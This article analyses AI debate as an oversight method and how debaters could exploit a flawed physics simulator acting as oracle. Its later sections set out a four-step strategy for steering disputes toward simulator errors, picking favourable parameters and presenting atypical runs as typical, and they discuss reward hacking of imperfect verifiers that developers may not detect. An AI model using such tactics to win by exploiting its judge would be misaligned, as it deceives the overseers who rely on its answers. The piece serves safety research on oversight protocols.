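# How AI debaters could exploit simulator flaws to win empirical disputes

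## AI debate and the use of a simulator to settle a factual dispute

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI debaters argue for competing answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

When two AI debaters disagree about a physical fact, such as whether a drone will hold its course, argument alone may not settle the dispute. A judge who cannot answer the question needs an outside source, or oracle. One option is a simulator, a program that uses a model of a physical situation to compute what would happen. But simulators are wrong in some situations, and a debater rewarded for winning gains as much by exploiting a simulator's error as by being right. The harm depends on how the debate uses the simulator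 and on what the simulator leaves out.

### The debate game

In the debate Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters receive a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge's instruction could be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses. Copies of the same network can play both sides, which keeps them about equally strong. Both can give the same answer if they predict it will win.

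Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side gives up because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. A full case for Bali would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, including a comparison of the beaches, but the debate has followed only one path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that this path is still evidence about the whole tree, provided that strong opponents chose it.

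All of this depends on the 2018 paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which the paper treats as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In theory, with perfect play, a judge of modest ability can settle extremely hard problems this way. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out, however, that the 2018 paper mentioned the zero-sum game only briefly and did not analyse it.

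An example from mathematics shows how debate narrows a dispute. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and so on. Twenty rounds reduce a range of about a million numbers to a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate in general as a process that "eventually zooms in on" a claim that is easy to verify. Such a claim is called a leaf claim because it is at the end of one branch of the argument.

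Debaters can use the same halving method to find an error in a long computer simulation. Alice gives the state of the simulated system at the midpoint and the end, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can recompute. Irving and colleagues warn that this works only for deterministic simulations. If every step contains some randomness, a dishonest debater can choose the random values so that each step looks plausible but the end result is wildly improbable.

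"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. A judge trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels of its strokes was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, then took turns revealing pixels to that judge. The liar could choose which pixels to show but could not fake one. When the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images.

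"AI safety via debate" states that debate works only if the context that the debaters reveal "cannot be a lie", and that two agents cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever uncovers the coin. A pixel from an image meets this condition, but the result of a simulated flight meets it only to the extent that the simulator matches the world.

### Why a judge might want a simulator

The judge in the original proposal is a person. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a follow-up project at OpenAI in 2019 that looked for ways to help people without expertise get correct answers from experts. Physical questions are hard for such people. Many expect an object that has been moving along a curve to keep curving, according to *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding*. How much this matters is debatable. The same article considers people's predictions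 nearly optimal for most purposes, and *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* notes that the most common answers in many of the classic studies agreed with Newton. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* describes a newer school of thought that blames many of the recorded errors on abstract, unrealistic test questions.

A better reason to use a simulator in debate is that intuition is poor at estimating quantities. Even someone with excellent intuition about motion cannot tell from a drone's control software and a map whether its success rate is 90% or 70%.

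A language model acting as judge would have similar trouble. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) reports that strong verbal reasoning generally does not translate into reliable physical prediction, and that researchers commonly respond by connecting the model to a simulator or another outside tool. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) uses simulators as the source of correct answers in training. Its software generates and simulates physical scenes, turns the results into questions with checkable answers, and rewards a language model for answering correctly. Models trained only on this simulated data improved on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The paper warns that simulator-made answers may carry assumptions that fail in the real world. Its results also come from scenes that a program generated,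 whereas in a debate, debaters with a stake in the verdict would have a say in what the simulator runs.

Real tests avoid these worries but are slow and sometimes dangerous. A thousand ten-minute drone flights take about a week of continuous flying, and a bad controller would crash some of the drones. Training debaters makes the problem worse, since every practice debate needs a verdict. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, list the advantages of simulation: it is safe and cheap, it can run faster than real time with thousands of simulated robots in parallel, and it lets researchers repeat an experiment under identical conditions. Anyone who doubts a simulated result can run it again, but a flawed simulator will repeat the same wrong answer.

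Regulators already assess simulation results from interested parties. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) describes how much the agency should trust such results when a manufacturer submits them. A manufacturer wants approval much as a debater wants to win, but unlike an AI debater, it does not train against the regulator's software over many thousands of rounds.

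### What a simulator computes

A simulator keeps a list of numbers, the state, that describes the situation at one moment. For a drone the state includes position, velocity, tilt and the speed of each rotor. The program works out the forces on the drone, uses them to calculate the state a fraction of a second later, and repeats. That fraction of a second is the time step. In the simplest scheme, with time step *h*, mass *m* and total force *F*, the update for velocity *v* and position *x* is:

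$$v_{\text{new}} = v + h\,\frac{F}{m}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,v$$

The scheme treats velocity as constant within each step, although it actually changes. A stone dropped in a vacuum falls 4.90 metres in its first second. With a time step of a tenth of a second, the formula above gives 4.41 metres, and with a step of a thousandth it gives 4.895. Smaller steps and more sophisticated formulas generally bring the answer closer to the exact one but take more computing time. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), which replays recorded robot commands in simulation, advances the physics in steps of one millisecond and holds each command for about ten steps.

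The forces come from separate models. One widely used model treats the thrust of a drone's rotor as proportional to the square of the rotor's speed. Zhang and Geng (2026), in *Physics-infused Learning for Aerial Manipulator in Winds and Near-Wall Environments*, explain that this holds for hovering in still air but can change significantly in forward flight or wind. Contact between objects is even harder to model. Real surfaces deform, stick and slip, and most robot simulators replace all this with contact at single points, or with imaginary springs and dampers. The method varies between physics engines, such as PhysX and MuJoCo, and the *Genie Sim* study ran the same object experiments on both.

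Each of these models needs parameters, such as the drone's mass, the drag of its body and the friction of a surface. People can measure some of them, but others, like the time step, exist only in the computation. A free parameter is one that the question leaves open, so someone has to choose its value.

### Four kinds of flaw, and how engineers look for them

A simulator flaw is anything that makes the simulator's answer differ from reality. There are four main kinds:

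- A bug is a mistake in the program: one routine supplies the wind speed in kilometres per hour, and the routine that receives it expects metres per second.
- Numerical error comes from approximate arithmetic, as when the stone falls 4.41 metres instead of 4.90.
- Missing physics is an effect that the model leaves out: simulators rarely include the drop in a battery's voltage under load, so simulated motors keep a strength in a hard climb that real ones lose.
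- A wrong parameter is a false value in an otherwise sound model, for instance a simulated drone that weighs 1.2 kilograms when the real one, with its camera, weighs 1.5.

These flaws may not be visible on a screen. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of data for training robots, notes that simplified contacts and coarse time steps can produce motion that looks plausible but does not match a real robot's. A judge who watches a replay of the simulated flight therefore learns little about whether it is accurate.

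Engineers split the search for flaws into verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly computes the intended model. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, reduces it to asking whether the implementation is correct and how large the numerical error is. Validation checks that the model matches the world closely enough for the question at hand. Missing physics and wrong parameters are mostly a matter for validation, so a simulator can pass every verification test and still be wrong about the world. The halving debate about a simulation has the same limit. It lets the judge confirm that one step follows from the program's rules, which is verification, but doesn't show whether those rules describe reality.

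Validation also always applies to particular uses and inputs. NASA's modelling standard (NASA, 2024) defines it with respect to a model's intended uses, and calls the range of inputs for which the model's results compare well with reference data the "domain of validation". The software may let a user go outside that range, and it will usually still return a number. NASA's draft handbook on the subject (NASA, 2026) traces the guidance back to the investigation of the *Columbia* space shuttle accident, which called for better development and documentation of models across the agency.

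The difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in the world is the sim-to-real gap. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) turns it into a number by scoring the same controller twice and subtracting:

$$G(\pi) = \psi_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \psi_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

Here π is the controller and ψ is its score, such as the percentage of flights that succeed. A positive gap means the controller scores higher in the simulator than in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value instead, which suits engineers who want the two scores to match. In a debate the sign matters because it determines which side the error helps.

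### The drone example

The following case and its figures are invented. Two debaters disagree about whether an operator should approve a drone for a route that runs close to buildings. After some exchanges, the dispute narrows to one leaf claim. Debater A claims that the drone's controller keeps it within one metre of its planned path on at least 90% of flights along the route, and debater B denies it. Gusts make every flight a little different, so no single simulation step can settle the claim. The judge runs the simulated flight many times and counts the successes.

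This simulator leaves out airflow near walls, as a real one might. A rotorcraft's own airflow pushes it towards a nearby wall, and according to *Autonomous Flights inside Narrow Tunnels* (2025), researchers have yet to find a model of this effect as simple as the one they use for flight near the ground. Wind around buildings also varies sharply from place to place, and Zhang and Geng note that simplified thrust models often fail to capture such conditions. Detailed fluid simulation could do better, but they consider that it needs too much computation to run in real time. A judge could wait longer than a flying drone can, though perhaps not for thousands of flights. Some simulators make the wall effect optional. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for drones that handle objects, a separate stage of the calculation adds a sideways pull that fades exponentially with distance from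 the wall. With that stage off, the program leaves the thrust unchanged, and the drone flies as if the wall had no effect on the air.

The hypothetical simulator is accurate in open air. Near walls, it overestimates the success rate, even placing it slightly above the open-air rate, because it models how buildings block some of the wind but leaves out their other effects on the air.

| Where the drone flies | Share of ordinary use | Success rate in the simulator | Success rate in reality | Sim-to-real gap |
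|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open air | 99% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Near walls | 1% | 97% | 70% | 27 points |
| Average over ordinary use | 100% | 95.02% | 94.75% | 0.27 points |

The judge simulates the route, gets a 97% success rate, and rules for A because this exceeds the 90% in A's claim. But B was right, because the drone would stray more than a metre from its path on three in ten real flights, making the real success rate only 70%. Verification would not have caught the flaw, since the program has no bugs and its arithmetic is correct. If A had claimed only a 60% success rate, the flaw would not have changed the verdict, since the simulated and real rates both exceed 60%.

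The bottom row of the table shows how easily such a flaw can escape notice. On average, the simulator is off by about a quarter of a percentage point over the natural distribution, which is the mix of questions it would receive in ordinary use.

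## What debate proves when a simulator gives the answer

Researchers have proved that honest debaters win under certain rules. The proofs assume that an oracle answers the last question, and they define a correct verdict as one that agrees with the oracle. When the oracle is a simulator, a debate can therefore meet every condition of a proof and still end in a verdict that is wrong about the real world.

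### Experiments that exclude the real world

Kovařík and Carey, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the judge's outside checks a precise form. Their model starts with a set *W* of possible worlds, one of which, *w*, is the real one. The debaters see *w* and the judge does not. When the argument ends, the judge performs an experiment *e*, which maps the real world to a set of worlds *e(w)*, and learns that

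$$w \in e(w).$$

An experiment can be vague. If it shows only that the drone's success rate near walls is between 50% and 99%, it rules out very little, but the result is true. Kovařík and Carey describe experiments as a source of information that requires fewer resources and is "possibly less reliable". In the formal definition, however, a poor experiment can only leave the judge with too many possible worlds, and it never rules out the real one.

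A flawed simulator can lead a judge to rule out the truth. In the drone example, the simulated success rate near walls is 97%, but the real rate is 70%. A judge who trusts the simulator and allows a percentage point either way for chance concludes that the rate is between 96% and 98%, which excludes the real rate. If the judge treats that conclusion as certain, the judge gives the real rate a probability of zero, and further argument can't change that.

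In the same model, a function τ gives the distance between an answer and the truth. The debate error is that distance for the winning answer. A debate promotes truth if its error is zero whenever both debaters play as well as possible.

Kovařík and Carey work this out for a simplified game in which each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1. If the judge ends up believing *b*, and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater's reward is

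$$u_1 = |b-a_2| - |b-a_1|,$$

and the second debater's reward is the negative of this. Being closer to the judge's final belief is all that pays. Suppose the judge adopts the simulator's figure whatever the debaters say, so that *b* = 0.97. A debater who answers 0.97 against an opponent who gives the true 0.70 earns 0.27, and the honest opponent loses 0.27. Both debaters do best by answering 0.97, so the debate error under best play is 0.27. On the yes-or-no question of whether the rate is at least 90%, the winning answer is simply wrong.

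Neither stronger debaters nor a longer debate would help. Kovařík and Carey prove that their simplified game promotes truth if the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns to reveal, because an honest debater can then show the judge every relevant fact. They leave out lies about individual facts, on the grounds that a judge could test and penalise them. Establishing the facts and penalising lies both require a test that gives the right result. When the flawed simulator is the test, the true statement about flight near walls fails. The paper mentions related problems as future work, including judges with biased starting beliefs and debaters who learn to exploit a bug in the debate's implementation.

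### A protocol for an oracle with random answers

Gusts make simulated flights vary from run to run, so the judge needs a method for oracles with random answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) provides one. Its oracle represents human judgement and any other outside feedback, such as search results, sensor readings and the outputs of other software, so it can also represent a simulator. Each query runs one simulated flight and returns 1 if the drone stays within a metre of its path and 0 otherwise.

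The debate is about a procedure *M* that everyone knows in advance, such as a written plan for assessing a drone route. *M* consults the oracle at some of its steps and finally outputs 1 or 0. Debater A claims that *M* outputs 1 with a probability of at least two thirds, and debater B disputes this. They go through the procedure step by step:

1. A states the probability that the result of this step is 1, given the earlier results.
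2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If it is no larger than A's stated probability, the result is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. B either lets the debate continue or aborts it, which amounts to claiming that A's probability is wrong.
4. If B aborts, the judge queries the oracle *r* times about this step and calculates the share of 1s. B wins if that share differs from A's probability by at least 1/(4*d*). Otherwise A wins.

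If B never aborts, the result of the last step decides the debate.

This exchange of random numbers addresses Irving and colleagues' concern that a debater could choose random values dishonestly. If A supplies 0.62 and B supplies 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and its fractional part is 0.33. Separate copies of the debaters supply the numbers, so neither side can adjust its number to the other's. As long as one side draws honestly, the other cannot influence the outcome.

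The values of *d* and *r* depend on how strongly *M* reacts to small changes in the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *M* to be *K*-Lipschitz. This means that for any other oracle *O′*,

$$\sup_x \left|P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| \le K\,\sup_z\left|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

Here *x* is the question under debate, *z* is a question to the oracle, and "sup" is the largest value over all values of *z*. If no oracle probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability that *M* outputs 1 changes by at most *K* points. A procedure that asks the oracle one question and repeats the answer has *K* = 1. A procedure that outputs 1 only if ten separate checks all succeed can have *K* = 10, because ten small changes can add up.

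The protocol then sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, and the number of samples to

$$r = 192\,d^2\log 100.$$

The logarithm is natural. In the proof, the average of *N* samples is off by *s* or more with probability at most 2 exp(−*s*²*N*/3). With *s* = 1/(8*d*) and *N* = *r*, this bound is 2/100, which matches the failure rate used in the proof.

| | *K* = 1 | *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | 150 | 1,500 |
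| Tolerance, 1/(4*d*) | 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points | 1/6,000, or 0.017 percentage points |
| Samples, *r* | 19.9 million | 1.99 billion |

Numbers this large are practical only with a simulator. A single real drone would need about 378 years to complete 19.9 million ten-minute flights. If a computer can simulate one flight per second, a thousand computers would finish in under six hours. The exact constants matter less than their scale. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The constants in that version are somewhat different, and they advise readers to trust those.

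Debate guarantees that if *M* outputs 1 with a probability above two thirds, an honest A wins at least 60% of the time against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. If the probability is below one third, A wins at most 40% of the time against an honest B. To be more certain, the judge can repeat the debate and take the majority result. The number of oracle queries does not grow with the length of the procedure, so the judge can supervise very long computations by checking a single step. But these probabilities describe *M* running with the oracle that the judge actually queries. If that oracle is a bad simulator, the theorem still holds, but it describes what *M* would output with that simulator.

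### More runs remove noise but not bias

When the simulator is wrong, the debater who is right about the drone can lose. Suppose one step of the procedure asks for the probability that a flight near the walls stays on its path. A says 97%. B knows the real figure is 70% and aborts. The judge runs the simulator 19.9 million times, finds that the drone stays on its path in very close to 97% of runs, and rules for A. If A had given the true figure, B could have aborted and won, because 70% is 27 points away from the simulator's result and the tolerance is a sixth of a point.

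Running the simulator more often reduces noise, the random variation between runs. It has no effect on bias, the fixed difference between the simulator's long-run average and the real rate. After *n* runs, the typical distance between the judge's estimate and reality is

$$\sqrt{(0.97-0.70)^2+\frac{0.97\times 0.03}{n}}.$$

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, while the first stays the same.

| Simulated flights | Typical chance error around 97% | Typical distance from the real 70% |
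|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 points | 27.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.17 points | 27.0 points |
| 19.9 million | 0.004 points | 27.0 points |

A large number of runs can even make matters worse if the judge takes the small chance error as a sign of accuracy.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses the same rules with the same constants and finds that a debater can shade its stated probabilities slightly without changing who wins. With *K* = 1, A could say anything from about 96.8% to 97.2% here. This range is centred on the simulator's figure, so it doesn't help a debater who wants to report 70%. Holland and colleagues worry that debaters could use the leeway to pass hidden information to the judge, and they propose giving less weight to debaters who persistently deviate from the oracle. If the oracle is a flawed simulator, this remedy would give less weight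 to a debater who kept reporting real success rates.

The Lipschitz condition also shows how accurate a simulator would have to be. If its probabilities were within 1/150, or 0.67 percentage points, of the real ones on every possible question, then a procedure with *K* = 1 would shift by at most 0.67 points. The proof tolerates a shift of the same size from inaccurate statements by the debaters. The condition applies to the largest error on any question. The drone simulator's error averages 0.27 points over ordinary use, but it reaches 27 points near walls, about forty times the limit.

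Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a real oracle is likely to be flawed, and they leave open whether debate still works when the oracle answers a subset of questions wrongly. In slides for a 2024 machine-learning conference, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list noisy human judgement as a challenge that the protocol meets, but they likewise leave bias to future work, because debaters "may take advantage of questions that human judges systematically get wrong."

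For some questions, this reliance on the oracle does little harm. One example in the 2023 paper is a language model that drafts a legal contract, where human judgement defines what counts as correct. A simulator's output does not define the correct airflow near a wall in the same way.

### Later protocols still end with the oracle

Newer protocols improve other parts of debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address a trick in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one. In their version, A splits the question and B gives a probability for each part. A then picks a part where it thinks B's probability is off, and says whether it is too high or too low. This continues until the last round, where the oracle's answer, 1 or 0, settles the matter. If B's last probability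 is *p* and A has said that it is too low, A's reward for that round is

$$\text{oracle's answer} - p,$$

and B loses the same amount. Let a single simulated flight near the wall be the oracle's answer. If B gives the true rate of 0.70, A gains 0.27 on average by calling it too low. If B says 0.97, A can expect to gain nothing. B therefore does best in this round by reporting the simulator's rate, just as in the 2023 protocol.

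The guarantee for an honest A also needs a condition called stability, which limits how far errors can spread. If each part of the argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some fixed number ρ. In one of the paper's examples, two thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, the claim is that a majority do, and ρ is 4. Stability protects a conclusion that rests on many slightly uncertain pieces of evidence, but it doesn't help if the debate ends on a single piece that the oracle is certain to get wrong. The paper lists systematic errors in human input as a problem for future protocols.

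*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for the same class of problems. In its protocol, B can either show that A's argument depends too heavily on small errors or choose one part of it to dispute further. If A falsely claims that two thirds of the papers on a topic support a conclusion, when at most half do, at least a quarter of the papers on A's list of supporting papers must be misreported, so B has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim by picking one at random. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question and against any opponent, whereas the 2025 protocol guarantees honest answers only on average over many questions.

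This guarantee holds for the worst question and the worst opponent, but not for the worst oracle. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judge still decides the last claim directly. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theoretical work on debate also treats human judgement as a black box. They prove that no protocol that treats it this way can need substantially fewer queries than theirs.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead has the human carry out the checks and allows for human mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human performs the check incorrectly, and each application has to supply both rates. A simulator flaw would count toward the first rate. This makes the guarantees' dependence on the simulator explicit, but someone still has to find out how often the simulator is wrong about the kind of claims that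 debaters bring to it.

### Training rewards predictions of the simulator

The debaters in these protocols can also consult the oracle, but in practice they would not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that during training the debaters predict a human's answer from what they already know and what they learn from earlier debates. Only the judge asks an actual human. If a simulator replaces the human, the debaters learn to predict the simulator.

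A debater could learn to report either the drone's real success rate or the simulator's. In open air both rates are 95%, so both habits earn the same reward. Near walls the real rate is 70% and the simulator's is 97%, and the debater who says 97% wins. If one practice debate in a hundred is about walls, only that debate rewards one habit over the other, and it always favours the simulator's rate. Nothing in training corrects this, because no other debate shows what a real drone does near a wall. A debater can therefore learn to report the simulator's rate without intending to deceive, by repeating what has won before.

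This conclusion follows from the reward rules, not from an experiment. It also leaves open whether the debater's own knowledge changes. A debater could still know that the real rate is 70% and report 97% because that wins, or it could come to treat 97% as the real rate, and the debate record would look the same in both cases.

The error can also persist after the simulator is no longer in use. Under the 2023 scheme, the trained debaters still debate when a user asks them a question, but no human checks the result. The user trusts A's answer unless B objects. After training against the flawed simulator, A would say that the drone succeeds on 97% of flights near walls. B would have learned that it loses when it objects to this figure, so it would probably stay silent. Its silence would look like confirmation, although both debaters got the figure from the same flawed simulator.

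### A correct computation and a correct model

Debate is much better at settling whether someone ran the simulator correctly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study how little of a debate a judge has to read. A writes out every intermediate result of a computation. B points to one that does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that one. For a computation made up of *s* elementary logic operations, the judge has to read at most

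$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. A simulated flight that takes a trillion operations would require about 43 bits, most of which give the location of the alleged error. The result is for computations without randomness, so the debaters would have to fix the gusts before the run. It also assumes that B can find the error, which for a simulation means repeating the run and comparing.

This method catches a debater who misreports a run. Whether it catches a flaw in the simulator depends on the kind of flaw and on what the debaters agreed to check the run against. Suppose the program confuses kilometres per hour with metres per second. If the agreed procedure is the program's code, every step of the faulty run follows from the code and passes. If the debaters agreed on written equations instead, B can point to the step where the code departs from them.

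| Simulator flaw | Can recomputing expose it? | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Yes, if the debaters agreed on the intended equations | The equations |
| Numerical error | Often, by repeating the run with smaller time steps | More computing time |
| Missing physics | No | Measurements of the missing effect |
| Wrong parameter | No | A measurement of the parameter |

As with the halving method, missing physics and wrong parameters leave no faulty step for B to point to. B can argue that real walls disturb the air, but this can't change the verdict if the rules treat the simulator's answer as final. B needs other evidence, such as records of real flights near a wall, and rules that let this evidence count against the simulator. The 2023 protocol already allows sensor readings as oracle answers, so a judge could use such records under it. The verdict would then depend on how accurate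 the sensors are and whether the recorded flights resemble the disputed route.

A dispute over a parameter can be much easier to settle. If B says the real drone is heavier than the simulated one, the judge can weigh the real drone.

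## How a debater could steer a dispute to where the simulator is wrong

In ordinary use, one question in a hundred is about flight near a wall, which the hypothetical drone simulator gets wrong. But trained debaters use the arguments that win. If false claims win when they are about flight near walls but lose when they are about open air, a debater defending a false answer does best to argue about walls.

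### From a false claim to a win in four steps

Suppose the drone's operator has 100 routes, 99 in open air and one close to buildings. The operator asks whether there is any route on which the drone will stay within a metre of its path on at least 96% of flights. The answer is no, because the real success rate is 95% in open air and 70% near walls. Debater A answers yes and wins in four steps:

1. A learns where the simulator errs. It finds that simulated drones succeed on 97% of flights near walls.
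2. A divides the argument so that the dispute ends there. It names the route close to the buildings as the one that meets the target, and B has to dispute this or concede.
3. A chooses the free parameters. The question leaves the wind direction open, so A proposes a wind that the buildings block.
4. A presents the favourable run as typical. It describes the simulated conditions as an ordinary afternoon.

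The judge simulates the flights, finds that at least 97% succeed, and rules for A. The operator then prefers the one route on which the drone fails 30% of the time. A route picked at random would have succeeded 94.75% of the time on average. The simulator's accuracy on the other 99 routes did not help the judge, because A would have lost on any of them and so never mentioned them.

### Learning where the simulator errs

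Practice debates can teach a debater where to take an argument, just as they teach it to report the simulator's figures. Suppose A has two ways to argue for a false answer. One ends in open air and always loses, and the other ends near a wall and always wins. At first, A uses the wall argument in 1% of debates. If each round of training doubles the odds of the winning argument, A uses it in 56% of debates after seven rounds and in 99.4% after fourteen. The doubling rate is invented and real training is less regular, but any method that makes winning arguments more common will lead A to use the wall argument more often.

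A debater can learn faster from trial runs. If A can run the simulator, or a copy of it, before committing to an argument, it can try many scenarios and keep those that support its answer. A language model may also have read about typical simulator flaws. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that friction is hard to model and that simulations often have too little of it, so motor commands that work in simulation may be too weak to get a real robot moving. A debater who knew this could look for disputes about whether a motor is strong enough.

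The closest experiments come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks a language model's answers, for instance to coding problems, and rewards those it accepts. The verifier plays roughly the simulator's role, although no opponent argues against the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce an error. Random errors mostly delay learning, but when a model can exploit the verifier's acceptance of wrong answers, its progress stalls or collapses. The review adds that the evidence is strong in a narrow set of settings and limited elsewhere.

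A model does not need to read the verifier's code to find such errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes a search that assumes no access to the code and collects answers that a faulty verifier accepts but a stricter one rejects. A debater could search a simulator in a similar way, using its own knowledge of physics in place of the stricter verifier. Engineers could run the same search first, but finding no errors would not rule out errors in cases they hadn't tried.

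Random errors are much easier to handle than errors a debater can seek out. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat verifier errors as random, with a fixed rate ρ₀ of accepting wrong answers and another fixed rate ρ₁ of rejecting right ones. If both rates are known, a simple formula turns the observed reward *r* (1 or 0) into one that is correct on average:

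$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

Suppose a judge who relies on a simulator accepts 1% of false claims and never rejects a true one. With the correction, an accepted claim earns 1 and a rejected claim loses about 0.01. If the 1% were random, false claims would earn zero on average. But if the 1% consists of all the false claims about walls, a debater who always argues about walls earns 1 every time, and the correction never penalizes them.

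Developers might not notice a debater, A, steering disputes to where the simulator is wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a model's reward rises while its answers become less correct. They also show that what developers can observe during such training is generally not enough to detect the wrongly accepted answers. In a debate, developers would see A win more often, with the simulator's results supporting A each time. They would see the same thing if A were becoming more accurate. However, the paper's result is about a single model, and a debate also gives developers the opponent B's objections to examine.

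### Dividing the argument

The operator asked whether any route meets the target. One example is enough to prove that a route does, so A gets to choose the example. When B honestly objects, the claim goes to the simulator, which helps A.

The same problem arises in the prime-counting debate, where we can count the errors exactly. Suppose the judge tests whether an odd number *n* is prime by dividing 2 to the power *n* − 1 by *n* and checking whether the remainder is 1. Every odd prime passes this test, but so do 245 composite numbers below a million, the smallest of which is 341, or 11 × 31. The test is wrong for about one in 4,000 of the numbers below a million.

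A can exploit this by claiming that the range contains one more prime than it does. Each time A splits the range, it adds the extra prime to the count for the half that contains 341. B correctly identifies the half with the false count, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about whether 341 is prime. The judge's test wrongly classifies it as prime, so A wins unless the rules let B answer with the factors 11 and 31. B made no mistake, but A chose where to put the false claim, and B's correct objections led the judge to it.

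When A makes a claim about every case, B can choose which case to dispute. Suppose A truthfully claims that a drone meets its target on all of 100 routes, and the simulator has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing the drone on each route. The simulator then has a 63% chance of wrongly failing the drone on at least one route, and a dishonest B only has to find that route and dispute it. In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, B can likewise abort at any step. A long, honest argument therefore gives B more opportunities to exploit the simulator than a short one.

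### Which steps need intent

Here, a debater acts with intent if it has worked out that the simulator is wrong about something and chooses its argument for that reason. Practice debates could produce all four steps without intent.

| Step | How training alone could produce it | What intent would add |
|---|---|---|
| Learn where the simulator errs | Claims about certain situations keep winning | A search for flaws in an unfamiliar simulator |
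| Divide the argument | Divisions that win become more common | A plan made for one particular dispute |
| Choose the free parameters | Settings that win become habitual | Trial runs to find the best settings for this claim |
| Present the run as typical | Judges reward confident descriptions | Deliberate silence about runs that went badly |

The difference matters most after engineers repair the simulator. If they add the missing airflow, a debater with only a trained habit of arguing about walls will start to lose, at least until further training gives it a new habit. A debater that looks for flaws on purpose can start looking for the next one immediately. The debate transcripts might look the same in both cases, so a judge can't assume that a debater is using the simulator fairly just because it shows no sign of deceit.

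### Why a low average error rate does not protect the judge

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examined a closely related problem in May 2025. Their oracle is a person who gets some questions systematically wrong, and they assume that these questions are rare but that nobody knows which they are. With a simulator *S* in place of the person, the assumption becomes

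$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[S(x)\text{ is wrong}\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here *x* is a question to the simulator, μ is a distribution of questions, and ε is the largest share that the simulator may get wrong. It matters whether μ is the natural distribution or the induced distribution, which is the mix of questions that trained debaters bring to the simulator. The AISI researchers point out that the two can be extremely different, and that debaters may concentrate their questions within the small share that the simulator gets wrong.

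In the drone example, an answer counts as wrong if it leads to a false verdict on whether the success rate is at least 90%. On the natural distribution, ε is 1%. The table shows what happens as debaters bring more of their disputes near walls, with the simulator unchanged.

| Share of disputes near walls | Wrong verdicts | Average sim-to-real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.27 points |
| 10% | 10% | 2.7 points |
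| 50% | 50% | 13.5 points |
| 100% | 100% | 27 points |

A low natural error rate ε gives some protection if debaters can't change the mix of questions much. If no question becomes more than *k* times as common in debates as in ordinary use, the error rate in debates is at most *k* × ε. With *k* = 5, the drone simulator, whose ε is 1%, would be wrong in at most 5% of disputes. But debaters can raise the share of questions about walls from 1% in ordinary use to 100% in debates. That makes *k* = 100, and the limit on the error rate is then 100%.

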